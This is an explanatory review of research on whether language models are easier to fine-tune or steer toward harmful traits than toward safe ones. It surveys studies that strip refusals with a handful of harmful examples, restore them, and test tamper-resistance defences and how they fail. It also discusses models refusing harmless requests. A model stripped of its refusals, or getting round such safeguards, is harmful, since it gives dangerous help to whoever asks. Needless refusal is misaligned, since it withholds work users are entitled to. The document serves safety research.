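# Is it easier to push language models toward undesirable traits than toward desirable ones?

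## What "easier" means and how it can be measured

Large language models are programs that write text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The companies that build them try to instil traits they consider desirable, such as honesty, harmlessness and a habit of refusing requests for dangerous help. The undesirable traits are the opposites of these: dishonesty, harmfulness and compliance with dangerous requests. After the developer has finished, anyone who has a copy of a model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour), or who pays for a service that customises it, can train it further toward either kind of trait. The question is whether training a model in either direction is equally hard.

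The suspicion that language models are easier to push toward undesirable traits than desirable ones goes back at least to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). In that paper, Qi, Zeng and colleagues stripped OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo of most of its refusals with ten training examples, for less than twenty cents. They pointed to a "large asymmetry in investment" between the thousands or millions of examples developers use to make a model safe and the hundred or fewer that were enough to undo the work. But this compares building a trait with removing it. Knowing how many good examples it takes to put the trait back would settle the matter.

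### Ways of changing a model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Developers train the model on a vast collection of text, adjusting its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next piece. The text comes from all sorts of writers, so the model picks up undesirable traits as well as desirable ones.

Post-training turns the result into an assistant. It uses far less data, usually in several stages, and safety training belongs to it.

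Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on requests paired with the answers it should produce. Qi and colleagues define this as finding the change in weights Δθ that minimises −Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ), where uᵢ is a user's message, sᵢ is the standing instructions that precede it, aᵢ is the desired answer and θ is the starting weights. Minimising this sum makes the desired answers as probable as possible.

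Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) greatly reduce the memory and computing needed for either kind of training. The original weights stay frozen while training adjusts a set of small add-on matrices.

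In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a scoring procedure, often a second model trained on human ratings, rewards the better ones. Nobody has to write the right answer in advance, but the scoring procedure has to be able to identify it.

Steering changes a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights. In the version used in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026), the researcher averages the activations over responses that show a trait and subtracts the average over responses that do not. The researcher then multiplies this difference by a strength α and adds it to the activations while the model is writing. A positive α strengthens the trait, and a negative one should weaken it.

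None of these methods inherently favors desirable or undesirable traits. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, used the same six fine-tuning methods to damage four models and to repair two of them. They changed the training data and which answers counted as correct, using unsafe answers to damage the models and safe ones to repair them. So if one direction is easier, the reason must lie in the model's starting state, the data, what the trait requires, or how ease is measured, which turns out to cause much of the trouble.

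### Five senses of "easier"

By "easier", Qi and colleagues meant needing fewer examples or fewer training steps. This is the simplest measure to count, but also the most prone to unfair comparisons, because examples differ in how much they teach. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids this problem by measuring what share of a method's full effect remains when the method has less data. It found large differences between methods.

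"Easier" may also mean that a weaker push is enough. Steering strength is set as a number, but the same number can amount to a different push in different models. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that across several sizes of the Qwen3 model, the same nominal strength ranged from 12% to 27% of the size of the model's own activations, with no orderly relation to model size. Bigger models at first appeared easier to steer, but that effect disappeared once the researchers corrected for this and for other uncalibrated choices.

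Another measure is spread, which is how far a change reaches beyond the situations in the training data. A change that spreads is bigger than one that doesn't, even if both took the same effort to produce. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on bad answers in one narrow area. To measure spread, experimenters have to exclude the trained subject from the test. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) sorts 3,202 test items into 15 subject areas and drops any that match the area of the fine-tuning, so a model trained to give bad medical advice isn't tested on medical questions.

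A push can also be called easy if it does little damage to a model's other abilities. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models and found that larger effects mostly come with larger side effects. No steering method had a larger effect than a well-written prompt without also doing more harm elsewhere. Pushing a model towards a desirable trait can do this kind of harm too. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports that general performance is best at zero strength and falls as steering gets stronger in either direction.

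Finally, an easy change might be one that survives further training or an attempt at repair. Zhang and colleagues alternately damaged and repaired models over several rounds. Over those rounds, both damage and repair became harder, and the models' general usefulness declined.

These senses of "easier" may not agree. In the same experiments, one fine-tuning method needed the fewest examples to make models unsafe, another made them most unsafe, and a third was best at repairing them. A claim that bad traits are easier to induce is therefore incomplete without a stated sense of "easier".

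### Headroom

If a model refuses 98% of harmful requests, its refusal rate can fall by 98 percentage points but rise by only two. The distance between a score and its limit is called headroom, and a model that has just been through safety training has almost all of its headroom in the undesirable direction. A harmful change can therefore move the score much further than an improvement can, whatever the model is like inside.

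One remedy is to measure changes in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a refusal rate of 98% means odds of 49 to 1 and log-odds of about 3.9. Lowering the log-odds by 2 reduces the refusal rate to about 87%, while raising them by 2 increases it to about 99.7%. For a model that refuses only 5% of harmful requests, the same two changes give refusal rates of about 0.7% and 28%, so the upward change is now larger in percentage points.

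| Refusal at the start | Push in log-odds | Refusal afterwards | Change in points | Share of headroom used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | −2 | 87% | −11 | 11% |
| 98% | +2 | 99.7% | +1.7 | 86% |
| 5% | +2 | 28% | +23 | 24% |
| 5% | −2 | 0.7% | −4.3 | 86% |

Both models received the same pushes. In the first model, refusal falls about six times as far as it rises, so an experimenter who worked only with that model would report that refusal is fragile. The asymmetry is reversed in the second model, where refusal seems easy to teach and hard to remove.

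The last column of the table shows that dividing by headroom introduces a bias of its own, because it exaggerates shifts in whichever direction has less room. Domingues and colleagues use a correction of this kind, Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r), where r is the rate of some bad behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate after. They had good reason to, since deception, as they measure it, already ran at 46% to 70% in their starting models, which limited how much it could rise. The formula suits their purpose of comparing one harmful shift with another, but it would be a poor way to compare harm with improvement, because 1 − r is the room a model has to get worse and the formula divides by it even when the model gets better.

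Percentage points and shares of headroom therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same push, while log-odds show no difference. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues for odds on common-sense grounds. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four points, but the first is plainly the larger change in behaviour. Measured in odds, the moves from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50% and from 96% to 98% are all about the same size, because each roughly doubles the odds.

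For steering, both theory and experiment support measuring changes in log-odds. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) assumes that models represent concepts as directions in their activations, and derives that steering with strength m adds a·m to the log-odds of the behaviour, where a is a constant. In percentages, this gives an S-shaped curve, flat near 0% and 100% and steep in the middle. The paper tests the prediction mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with yes-or-no questions about whether it would say things a psychopath or a narcissist might say. Predictions for strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the model's actual answers at 0.98. The rule broke down at high strengths, and it covers only steering and examples placed in the prompt. For fine-tuning, log-odds are still only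 a sensible convention.

They also have a practical weakness near the limits. On 300 harmful requests, a refusal rate of 98% means the model complied with six, and a rate of 99.7% means it complied with one. The upward push in the table is then a difference of only five answers, and a slightly different set of requests might erase it. At the limit itself, no comparison is possible. *One Axis, No Brake*, a 2026 paper on models that change their answers to match those of their peers, tested whether steering could suppress harmful conformity and spare the helpful kind. On one test, steering raised accuracy to 100% in both conditions, and the researchers rightly drew no conclusion from this result.

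Headroom probably explains part of some findings that seem to show a difference between good and bad traits. Zeng and colleagues steered two models towards 53 traits and found the largest gains on exaggerated or unwelcome ones, such as hyperbole and hallucination. The nine traits like resourcefulness and collaboration rose by an average of only 3.8 points out of 100 in one model and 2.4 in the other. But those nine already scored 70 or above before steering, and the study did not systematically push traits downwards, the direction in which these nine had more room to move.

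Headroom does not fully explain why models are easier to push in one direction than the other. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) separate a model's skewed starting point from its resistance to moving in a direction where it has room, and find both. The clearest evidence comes from Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026). In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, they gave models forced choices between two groups of people, such as which to save from death, and added a short cue favouring one group or an otherwise identical cue favouring the other. They measured asymmetry as the difference between the two shifts in log-odds. Where a model began with no detectable preference, and so had about equal room to move either way, the two cues had significantly different effects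 in 44% of the life-and-death conditions and 39% of those drawn from a standard test of social bias.

Models were sometimes easier to push in the desirable direction. On one part of the bias test, they linked negative traits with poor people in 68% of their choices, and they were much easier to push away from this stereotype than further toward it.

### More refusal is not always better

The worked example simplifies refusal by treating it as a scale with a good end. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) illustrates the problem with two questions: "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?" A model that refuses both is wrong to refuse the second, but a score that counts only refusals of harmful requests does not measure that error.

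How often a model refuses harmless requests bears little relation to how often it gives harmful answers to toxic ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both rates in 21 open models and found a correlation of −0.03. On one of their tests, Llama 3 8B refused 11% of harmless requests and gave harmful answers to 0.3% of toxic ones. A small DeepSeek model refused only 0.26% of harmless requests but answered 30% of toxic ones harmfully. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both, with 41% and 12%, while Qwen 2.5 7B kept both below 1%. Needless refusals were also easier to measure. Two automatic judges agreed closely about them, but much less about which answers were harmful.

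Safety training can itself cause the needless refusals. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a model trained on harmful requests paired with refusals learns to react to cues in the wording, many of which are harmless. Kim and Kim trace part of the problem to stock refusal phrases in the training answers. When they trained on the explanations without those phrases, needless refusals fell and safety stayed about the same. The trade-off is therefore not inevitable, but it is common enough that *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) combines both kinds of refusal in a single score. One earlier method in its comparison refused harmful requests well but greatly increased refusals of harmless ones.

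This matters for the opening observation, because a model can refuse more either by refusing requests of every kind more often or by getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and only the second is an improvement. Removing refusals doesn't require the model to distinguish between requests at all. The true opposite of a model that complies with everything is one that refuses everything, and that might also take very few examples to train. Comparing the training needed for blanket compliance with the training needed for good judgement means comparing tasks of different difficulty, so the result depends on that difficulty as much as on whether the trait is desirable. Good behaviour may be more complicated than bad behaviour and so need more training, which is arguably the asymmetry people worry about, but that would be a fact about what the traits require, not evidence that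 models lean towards bad behaviour.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test pushes the same trait in both directions, using the same method and amount of data, and scores the results on the same measure. Ideally, the two datasets contain identical requests and differ only in their answers, which should be similar in incidental features such as length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly put models through bad and good training. When they controlled for differences in response length, the rapid recovery reported in earlier work largely disappeared.

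The test should also start with both a model that mostly has the trait and one that mostly lacks it, or with a model near the middle. A test of refusal needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

The measurement also needs a check on coherence, meaning whether the answers are clear and relevant, regardless of whether they are ethical. An incoherent model no longer refuses requests, but it gives no dangerous help either, so its score could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to its traits. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. As they increased the steering strength, expression of the trait typically rose, peaked at a moderate strength and then fell, while coherence fell throughout. Researchers usually discard incoherent answers before scoring, as Domingues and colleagues do, though they warn that the remaining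 answers may be few and unrepresentative. They also test general ability separately. The model that seemed most susceptible to bad training in their study had lost almost seven points on general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may have been incompetence.

Few studies meet all of these conditions. Zhang and colleagues used the same six methods and the same measure in both directions, but they damaged their models with one dataset and repaired them with others, and their measure covers only answers to unsafe questions. Domingues and colleagues made a counterpart to twelve of their thirteen harmful datasets, with the same requests but good answers, and trained a second copy of each model on it. The second copies barely changed, but they had all started as finished assistants and had little room to improve on most of the behaviours. Blandfort and colleagues come closest to a mirrored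 design, with pushes that differ only in the group they name, but these pushes are short additions to a prompt and do not change the model's weights.

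## Removing refusals by fine-tuning and putting them back

The first experiments on this question measured only how much fine-tuning it takes to remove refusals. In October 2023, the same month that Qi and colleagues reported their ten-example result on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Yang, Wang and colleagues did much the same to open models in *Shadow Alignment*. With 100 harmful examples and one hour of computing on a GPU, they got eight models from five organisations to give harmful answers, and the models still responded properly to ordinary requests. In April 2026, *The Art of (Mis)alignment* by Zhang and colleagues examined both removing refusals and restoring them.

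### Thirteen examples

The researchers worked with four small open chat models. To remove the models' refusals, they collected 390 unsafe questions, 30 in each of 13 categories such as fraud and malware, and paired each question with one answer that complied and one that declined. They used six fine-tuning methods. Four of these, LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA and IA3, trained the models to imitate example answers. The other two were DPO and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). ORPO trains a model to imitate the preferred answer and also raises that answer's odds relative to those of the rejected one.

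Zhang and colleagues then asked each model 1,900 other unsafe questions. Three language models judged whether each answer was unsafe, and the majority verdict was used. These verdicts matched human judgments on 84% of a sample of 200 answers. The table gives the results for two of the methods with all 390 examples, and the shifts in log-odds that the percentages imply.

| Model | Unsafe answers at the start | After LoRA | After ORPO | Log-odds shift, LoRA | Log-odds shift, ORPO |
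|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 9B | 25% | 75% | 69% | +2.2 | +1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 74% | 76% | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 53% | 78% | 77% | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 9% | 80% | +1.5 | +5.2 |

LoRA needed far fewer than 390 examples. Training on one example per category, 13 in all, sharply raised the share of unsafe answers in every model except Gemma 2, and the effect levelled off at about five examples per category. ORPO's effect grew more gradually. IA3 and DPO did little damage with any amount of data.

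The fine-tuned models kept most of their general ability. Their average score on four tests of knowledge, arithmetic, reading and common sense fell from 74.7 to 73.6 after ORPO and to 68.5 after LoRA. Part of the larger drop after LoRA occurred because Llama 3.1 stopped following the required answer format on about a fifth of the reading questions.

Gemma 2 looks like an exception, and Zhang and colleagues call it the most resilient of the four models. It looks that way partly because it started so low. LoRA took Gemma 2 from 2% to 9% and Llama 3.1 from 35% to 74%. For anyone using the models, 9% and 74% are very different, but in log-odds the two shifts are about equal, and Gemma 2's is larger than Mistral's. Gemma 2 did resist AdaLoRA on any scale, since that method left it where it was while taking Llama 3.1 to 76%. But ORPO moved Gemma 2 further than it moved any other model, to 80%.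 Retraining all of Gemma 2's weights by plain imitation got it only to 51%, so ORPO's advantage came from its training objective, not from how much of the model it could change.

The researchers also decoded word predictions from Gemma 2's intermediate layers as it processed one unsafe question. In the original model, apologies appeared in roughly the last third of the layers. They were still there after LoRA and weaker after DPO, while ORPO had replaced them with harmful content. One question is weak evidence for a mechanism, but the pattern is consistent with the scores.

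### A partial recovery

To repair the damaged versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, Zhang and colleagues trained them on either 950 examples from safe-rlhf or 500 from hh-rlhf, two public collections of human preferences. The models recovered only partly, and the larger set worked better. With the smaller set, LoRA and the three related methods lowered the share of unsafe answers by at most 20 percentage points in the versions of Llama 3.1 that LoRA, QLoRA or AdaLoRA had damaged.

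DPO had been nearly useless for damaging models, but it was the most effective method of repairing them, except when the damage had been done with LoRA or QLoRA. It also tended to reduce Llama 3.1's general ability the most. LoRA could reduce it substantially too. In one case, using LoRA with the smaller dataset to repair a copy of Llama 3.1 that IA3 had damaged only moderately lowered the model's general score from 77.5 to 55.8.

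Most methods had failed to make Gemma 2 unsafe, and when the researchers gave those nearly intact copies further safety training with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO, the copies gave more unsafe answers than before. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this, but two things probably contribute. First, a model that gives unsafe answers to only 2% of unsafe questions has almost no room to improve, so most disturbances will make it less safe. Second, the preferred answer in preference data only has to be better than the rejected one, so it may still be poor. All three methods train the model to imitate the preferred answer directly, whereas DPO trains it only on the comparison between the two answers.

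The experiment in which damage and repair both grew harder used ORPO on Llama 3.1 over five rounds. The scores after damage and after repair drew closer together, and the growing resistance didn't favour either direction. Each round adds to the earlier changes without erasing them, which may be why neither damage nor repair could match its first result again.

### Thirteen against 950 is not a ratio

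Thirteen harmful examples, the fewest that Zhang and colleagues tried, were enough for a clear effect. They used 950 good examples to restore refusals and didn't test other amounts, so 13 might have done nearly as well, or nothing at all. The study therefore doesn't show that refusals are some seventy times harder to restore than to remove.

The two kinds of data also differed in variety. The harmful set contrasts plain compliance with stock refusals, and every example pushes toward compliance. The preference sets contrast better answers with worse ones over a wide range of situations, and many of the better answers needn't be refusals. Zhang and colleagues use this difference to explain why ORPO was best for damage and DPO for repair. They argue that imitation works well when the target is uniform, but when the target is varied it tends to pick up the surface wording of the examples and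 miss the preference behind them. This is plausible, but in their main experiments the data changed whenever the direction did, so the effect of the data can't be separated from the effect of the direction.

They ran one nearly matched comparison, reported in an appendix. They used ORPO both to damage Llama 3.1 and to repair it, with the same 390 examples but with the preferred and rejected answers swapped for the repair. The swapped examples repaired the model better than either of the two preference collections, although they were the smallest of the three datasets. So a shortage of examples did not limit the other repairs.

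The swapped data covered exactly the questions used to damage the model, and its good answers were all explicit refusals, which suit a test with no harmless questions. Someone repairing a model in practice might not have these advantages. The swap also did not return the model to its starting point, and over repeated rounds the two scores again moved closer together.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar the harmful answers within each category were to one another, and report that models became unsafe most readily in the categories with the most uniform answers. Malware had the most uniform answers and was among the worst affected categories, while legal opinions ranked near the bottom on both measures. The pattern is loose, since illegal activity was also among the worst affected but ranked only tenth of the 13 categories for uniformity. But if uniform answers are easier to learn,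 blanket refusal should be one of the easiest behaviours to teach, because refusals are even more alike than malware instructions.

### Repair with a single example

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, tested how much data it takes to restore refusals. They removed the refusals of several models by fine-tuning them on 100 harmful examples, then trained each model on a single harmful request paired with a refusal. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.5% of 330 dangerous requests originally, 95.5% after the harmful fine-tuning, and none after training on the one safe example. The corresponding figures were 23.6%, 98.5% and 16.4% for Mistral 7B, and 12.1%, 98.8% and 10.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Models fine-tuned on 500 or 1,000 harmful examples recovered just as fully. Further safe examples added little safety and began to reduce performance on the task the models had also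 been learning.

The one example was not a random one. The researchers had 256 candidates, and they looked for the selection w that minimises

E_harm[KL(π₀ ‖ π_w)] + E_task[KL(π* ‖ π_w)] + λ‖w‖².

Here π₀ is the original safe model, π* the damaged one and π_w the repaired one, and KL measures how far apart two models' answers are. The first term favours answers to harmful requests like those of the original model, the second favours unchanged performance on ordinary tasks, and the last keeps the selection small. Choosing the example therefore takes a good deal of information, including how the undamaged model behaves, but the choice mattered less than one might expect. On Llama 2 7B, training on a single refusal about a particular subject, such as fraud or financial advice, cut harmful answers from 95.2% to between 0.6% and 16.4%. More general refusals cut them to 0.3% or less.

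The repair with general refusals worked, but it may not have restored the models' original judgement. All three models ended up giving fewer harmful answers than before they were damaged, so they may have become more cautious than the originals. They were not refusing everything, since their scores for general knowledge and conversation hardly changed. However, the study did not test harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, so it can't show whether the models regained their old judgement or just became more likely to refuse.

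Zhang, He and colleagues explain the result by looking at the gradient, the change in weights that an example would produce in training. For a refusal, most of the gradient lies in a small number of directions. Different refusals produce nearly the same change, which points almost opposite to the change from harmful examples. Moving the weights along just 20 of these directions was enough to restore refusals. The researchers also prove a bound on the number of training steps needed to get within ε of the best achievable loss. If the loss curves in only a few directions and meets some further assumptions about its shape, that number grows at most as r·(ℓ/μ)·log(Δ₀/ε), where r is roughly the number of directions that matter, ℓ and μ describe the shape of the loss, and Δ₀ is the starting distance from the best achievable loss. The size of the model doesn't appear in the bound. The proof isn't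 specific to safety, so it would apply equally to harmful training whose gradients were as concentrated.

A single example can also be enough to remove refusals. In *GRP-Obliteration*, a Microsoft study, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed refusals from 15 open models by training on one prompt. The models came from six families and included Gemma 2 9B and newer models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b went from answering 13% of the harmful requests on one test to answering 93%, but on another test it rose only from zero to 46%. The models' general ability typically stayed within a few percent of its original level. As with the repair, the single example is a little misleading, because the method is a form of reinforcement learning and the model learns mostly from the scores given to its many attempted answers.

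A single example can be enough to remove refusals or to restore them, so the number of examples needed no longer shows which is easier. This is probably because neither change requires the model to learn much. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, point out that pretrained models already have a great deal of harmful knowledge, and that harmful fine-tuning often just removes the refusals that kept them from sharing it.

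The ability to refuse seems to survive fine-tuning in the same way. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) studies models that had lost refusals through harmless fine-tuning. Training them on ten safe examples undid the effect of 100 harmless ones, and 50 undid the effect of 5,000. Without training, starting the model's answer with an apology cut harmful answers from 86% to 35% in one version of Llama 3.1. A fixed apology teaches the model nothing about safety, so the model must still have been able to distinguish which requests to refuse. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) builds on the same idea by copying a single direction from the original model's weights back into the weakened model. Earlier researchers had removed refusals by deleting that direction.

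These results cover restoring refusals, which the 2023 comparison between building and removing them left out. Restoring refusals seems to be about as easy as removing them, at least in a model that once had them.

*Safety at One Shot* repaired its model with a single example, while *The Art of (Mis)alignment* had only partial success with 950. The first trained on refusals and the second on graded preferences, and they also tested safety differently. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* counts some answers about law, health and money as unsafe. By that standard, the unmodified Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers 35% of the time, compared with 1.5% in *Safety at One Shot*. Restoring clear-cut refusals is a smaller job than improving a model's behaviour across all of these subjects.

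### Training refusals to survive

Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its refusals, and the developer can't restore them in that copy, even if restoring refusals is as easy as removing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that this makes safeguards much easier to remove from open models than from closed ones. Researchers have therefore tried to build refusals that survive fine-tuning.

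Kuo and colleagues describe two of these defences. The first, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), simulates an attack at each step of safety training by fine-tuning the model on harmful data. It measures how strongly the attacked model still favours refusing over complying, then adjusts the original weights to strengthen that tendency after an attack. It minimises E[L(attack(θ))], the expected harmfulness after an attack on weights θ, plus a term that preserves ordinary behaviour. The second, SEAM, trains the model until the weight change that improves harmful answers points in the opposite direction from the change that improves ordinary ones, so a successful attack leaves the model bad at everything.

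The largest independent test of such defences is *TamperBench*, by Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026). They subjected 21 open models, five of them already hardened, to nine kinds of tampering. For each model and attack, they searched for the version of the attack that did the most damage while reducing the model's general ability by no more than a tenth. Every model reached at least 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Early runs on larger models gave no sign that size protects against tampering. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.93.

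TAR reduced the worst result for Llama 3 8B by 0.12. But before any attack, the hardened model scored about 0.18 on a test of general knowledge, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version. Some of that loss came from failing to follow the answer format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues themselves applied seven defences to three models. Most of the defences barely changed the outcome, and two of them severely damaged the Llama models' abilities while leaving the models easy to corrupt.

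The defences worked better against a weaker attack, which used shorter training and only 2% harmful data. Against this attack, a carefully tuned defence called Booster cut the harmfulness of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07, though the gains for other models were smaller. Against the full-strength attack, the same tuned defences left harmfulness at 0.82 or more. These defences might help somewhat if a company fine-tunes models on its customers' data and worries that a little of it is harmful, but they wouldn't stop someone who wants to remove the refusals.

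These tests provide little evidence on whether models are easier to make worse than to make better, because they measure the worst outcome an attacker can reach. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 versions of each attack and kept the most harmful. Nobody in these studies searched as hard for the best repair or checked whether hardening a model also hinders improvement. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, resistance grew in both directions over repeated rounds, which suggests that a hardened model might also be harder to improve.

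Researchers often measure a defence by how many steps of harmful training it withstands. According to Hossain and colleagues, papers that introduce defences often report thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best methods withstand several hundred. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also gives a figure of several hundred for methods that try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Even withstanding thousands of steps may offer little protection in practice, since *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that running that many may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. It also names gpt-oss as the only leading open model whose developer had reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026)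 lists only two published defences, TAR and the earlier RepNoise, that give some resistance and have public models for others to examine.

An attacker may not need fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues tried two simple ways to get around refusals without training. On one test, the more effective of them raised harmful answers from 2% to 73% in a version of Llama 3.1 8B defended with SEAM. With TAR, the rate rose only from 5% to 26% on that test, but it rose from 4% to 62% on another. Adding a version of the attack to the defence's training reduced the success of these methods by 10% to 20%. Both defences had made refusals harder to train away, but they had not removed the knowledge that the model was refusing to share.

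That has led some researchers to target the dangerous knowledge itself. Deleting it from a finished model has mostly failed. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that such methods tend to hide the knowledge without removing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated some of the best methods. Leaving the knowledge out from the start has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models whose pretraining text had been filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (pieces of text) of harmful training. This test differs from the earlier ones, however, because the attacker has to teach the model something new instead of uncovering what it already knows.

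Even this result is disputed. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that two models can contain the same information and still respond very differently to training, depending on how their weights encode what they do. By changing only this encoding in an unfiltered model, it reproduced with little effort the resistance that had seemed to come from filtering. If this is right, an attacker's slow progress is not good evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

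## What unrelated training and random disturbance do to safety

In the experiments so far, researchers were trying to remove or restore refusals. Most people who fine-tune a model want something else, such as better code or answers in a company's house style. If their training also weakens refusals, the effect is unintended. Such changes bear directly on the main question because they show which way a model's traits move when nobody is trying to change them.

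Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that training on ordinary instruction data could weaken a model's refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) lists several later studies that confirmed this, including one in which training on long chains of reasoning harmed safety even more.

### Everyday instructions, code and mathematics

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed numbers, in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five harmless datasets: two of everyday instructions and one each of programming requests, school mathematics problems and medical exam questions. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds, then gave every model 288 harmful requests. The table shows the average share of these requests that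 five of the models answered, for training with low-rank adapters on 1,600 examples. The third column covers one of the two instruction datasets.

| Model | Before | Everyday instructions | Code | Mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 46.9% | 38.9% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 65.7% | 82.5% | 23.7% | 24.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 20.6% | 14.5% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
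| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0% | 23.0% | 9.0% | 28.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 17.0% | 15.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

Training on everyday instructions or code usually weakened refusals, while training on mathematics or medical questions usually didn't. The exception was OLMo 2, whose refusals weakened in all three runs on mathematics. Results also varied by chance, by as much as 26 percentage points between two runs with the same model and data. After the researchers retrained all the weights of two models on the instruction and code data, the models answered between 41% and 84% of the harmful requests.

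This pattern arises partly because most of the models already refused nearly all harmful requests, so they could hardly have become safer. But Ministral had plenty of room to improve, since it answered 24% of harmful requests at the start. All nine of its adapter runs on instructions or code made it less safe, and the six on mathematics or medicine left that rate within four percentage points of where it began.

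Some models did get safer. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 32B both answered fewer harmful requests after every run on mathematics or medicine, though for Qwen this was a drop from only six requests to between one and three. Gemma improved by 4 points, compared with a 13-point worsening after training on everyday instructions. The two effects were fairly close in size when measured in log-odds, with an average shift of −0.9 after medical training and +1.2 after everyday instructions.

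Instruction data does more damage than mathematics data, probably because its answers fulfil every request. It therefore contains more than a thousand demonstrations of compliance and no refusals. School mathematics problems look much less like harmful requests, so learning to solve them may interfere less with refusing harmful ones.

Training on mathematics does not reliably preserve safety, however. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses after adapter training on the same kind of mathematics problems. One of its two models was Llama 3.1 8B, which lost almost no safety in the experiments by Cao and colleagues. The results may differ because the two studies trained with different intensity. Either way, the subject of the training data is a poor predictor of how training will affect refusals.

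### Bending into the sensitive directions

Training on mathematics can affect a model's refusals, which is puzzling because earlier research found that safety depends on a small part of the model's billions of weights, and unrelated training should miss that part. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that training does miss it at first but then shifts towards it.

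Let θ* be the weights of the original safe model and Δθ the change that fine-tuning makes to them. Springer and colleagues measure safety by the log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers on safety-related prompts. For small changes, the loss of safety is about

Δu ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's answers to those prompts change when the weights move in a given direction. Its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … give the strength of that change along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If only the first d eigenvalues are large, safety depends on only d directions. M is the space those directions span, and P is the projection that gives the part of a movement lying in M.

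If fine-tuning moved the weights at random, then on average only d/n of the squared length of the movement would lie in M, where n is the number of weights. With n in the billions, safety would hardly change. But training follows the gradient g of the new task's loss, with the weights moving against it as training time t passes. Near the start, their path is

θ(t) − θ* = −t g + (t²/2) ∇g g + O(t³),

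where ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives of the new task's loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The first term is a straight line. If g points away from M, following that line does no harm. The second term is the bend in the path, and nothing prevents it from pointing into M.

The Alignment Instability Condition states when this happens. It has three parts:

1. Σ λⱼ over all j > d is at most ε, and λ_d ≥ λ. Safety depends strongly on d directions and hardly at all on the rest.
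2. ‖P g‖ ≤ ε. The new task's gradient at first almost entirely avoids those directions.
3. ‖F^½ P ∇g g‖ ≥ γ. The bend has a component in those directions, with a strength of at least γ.

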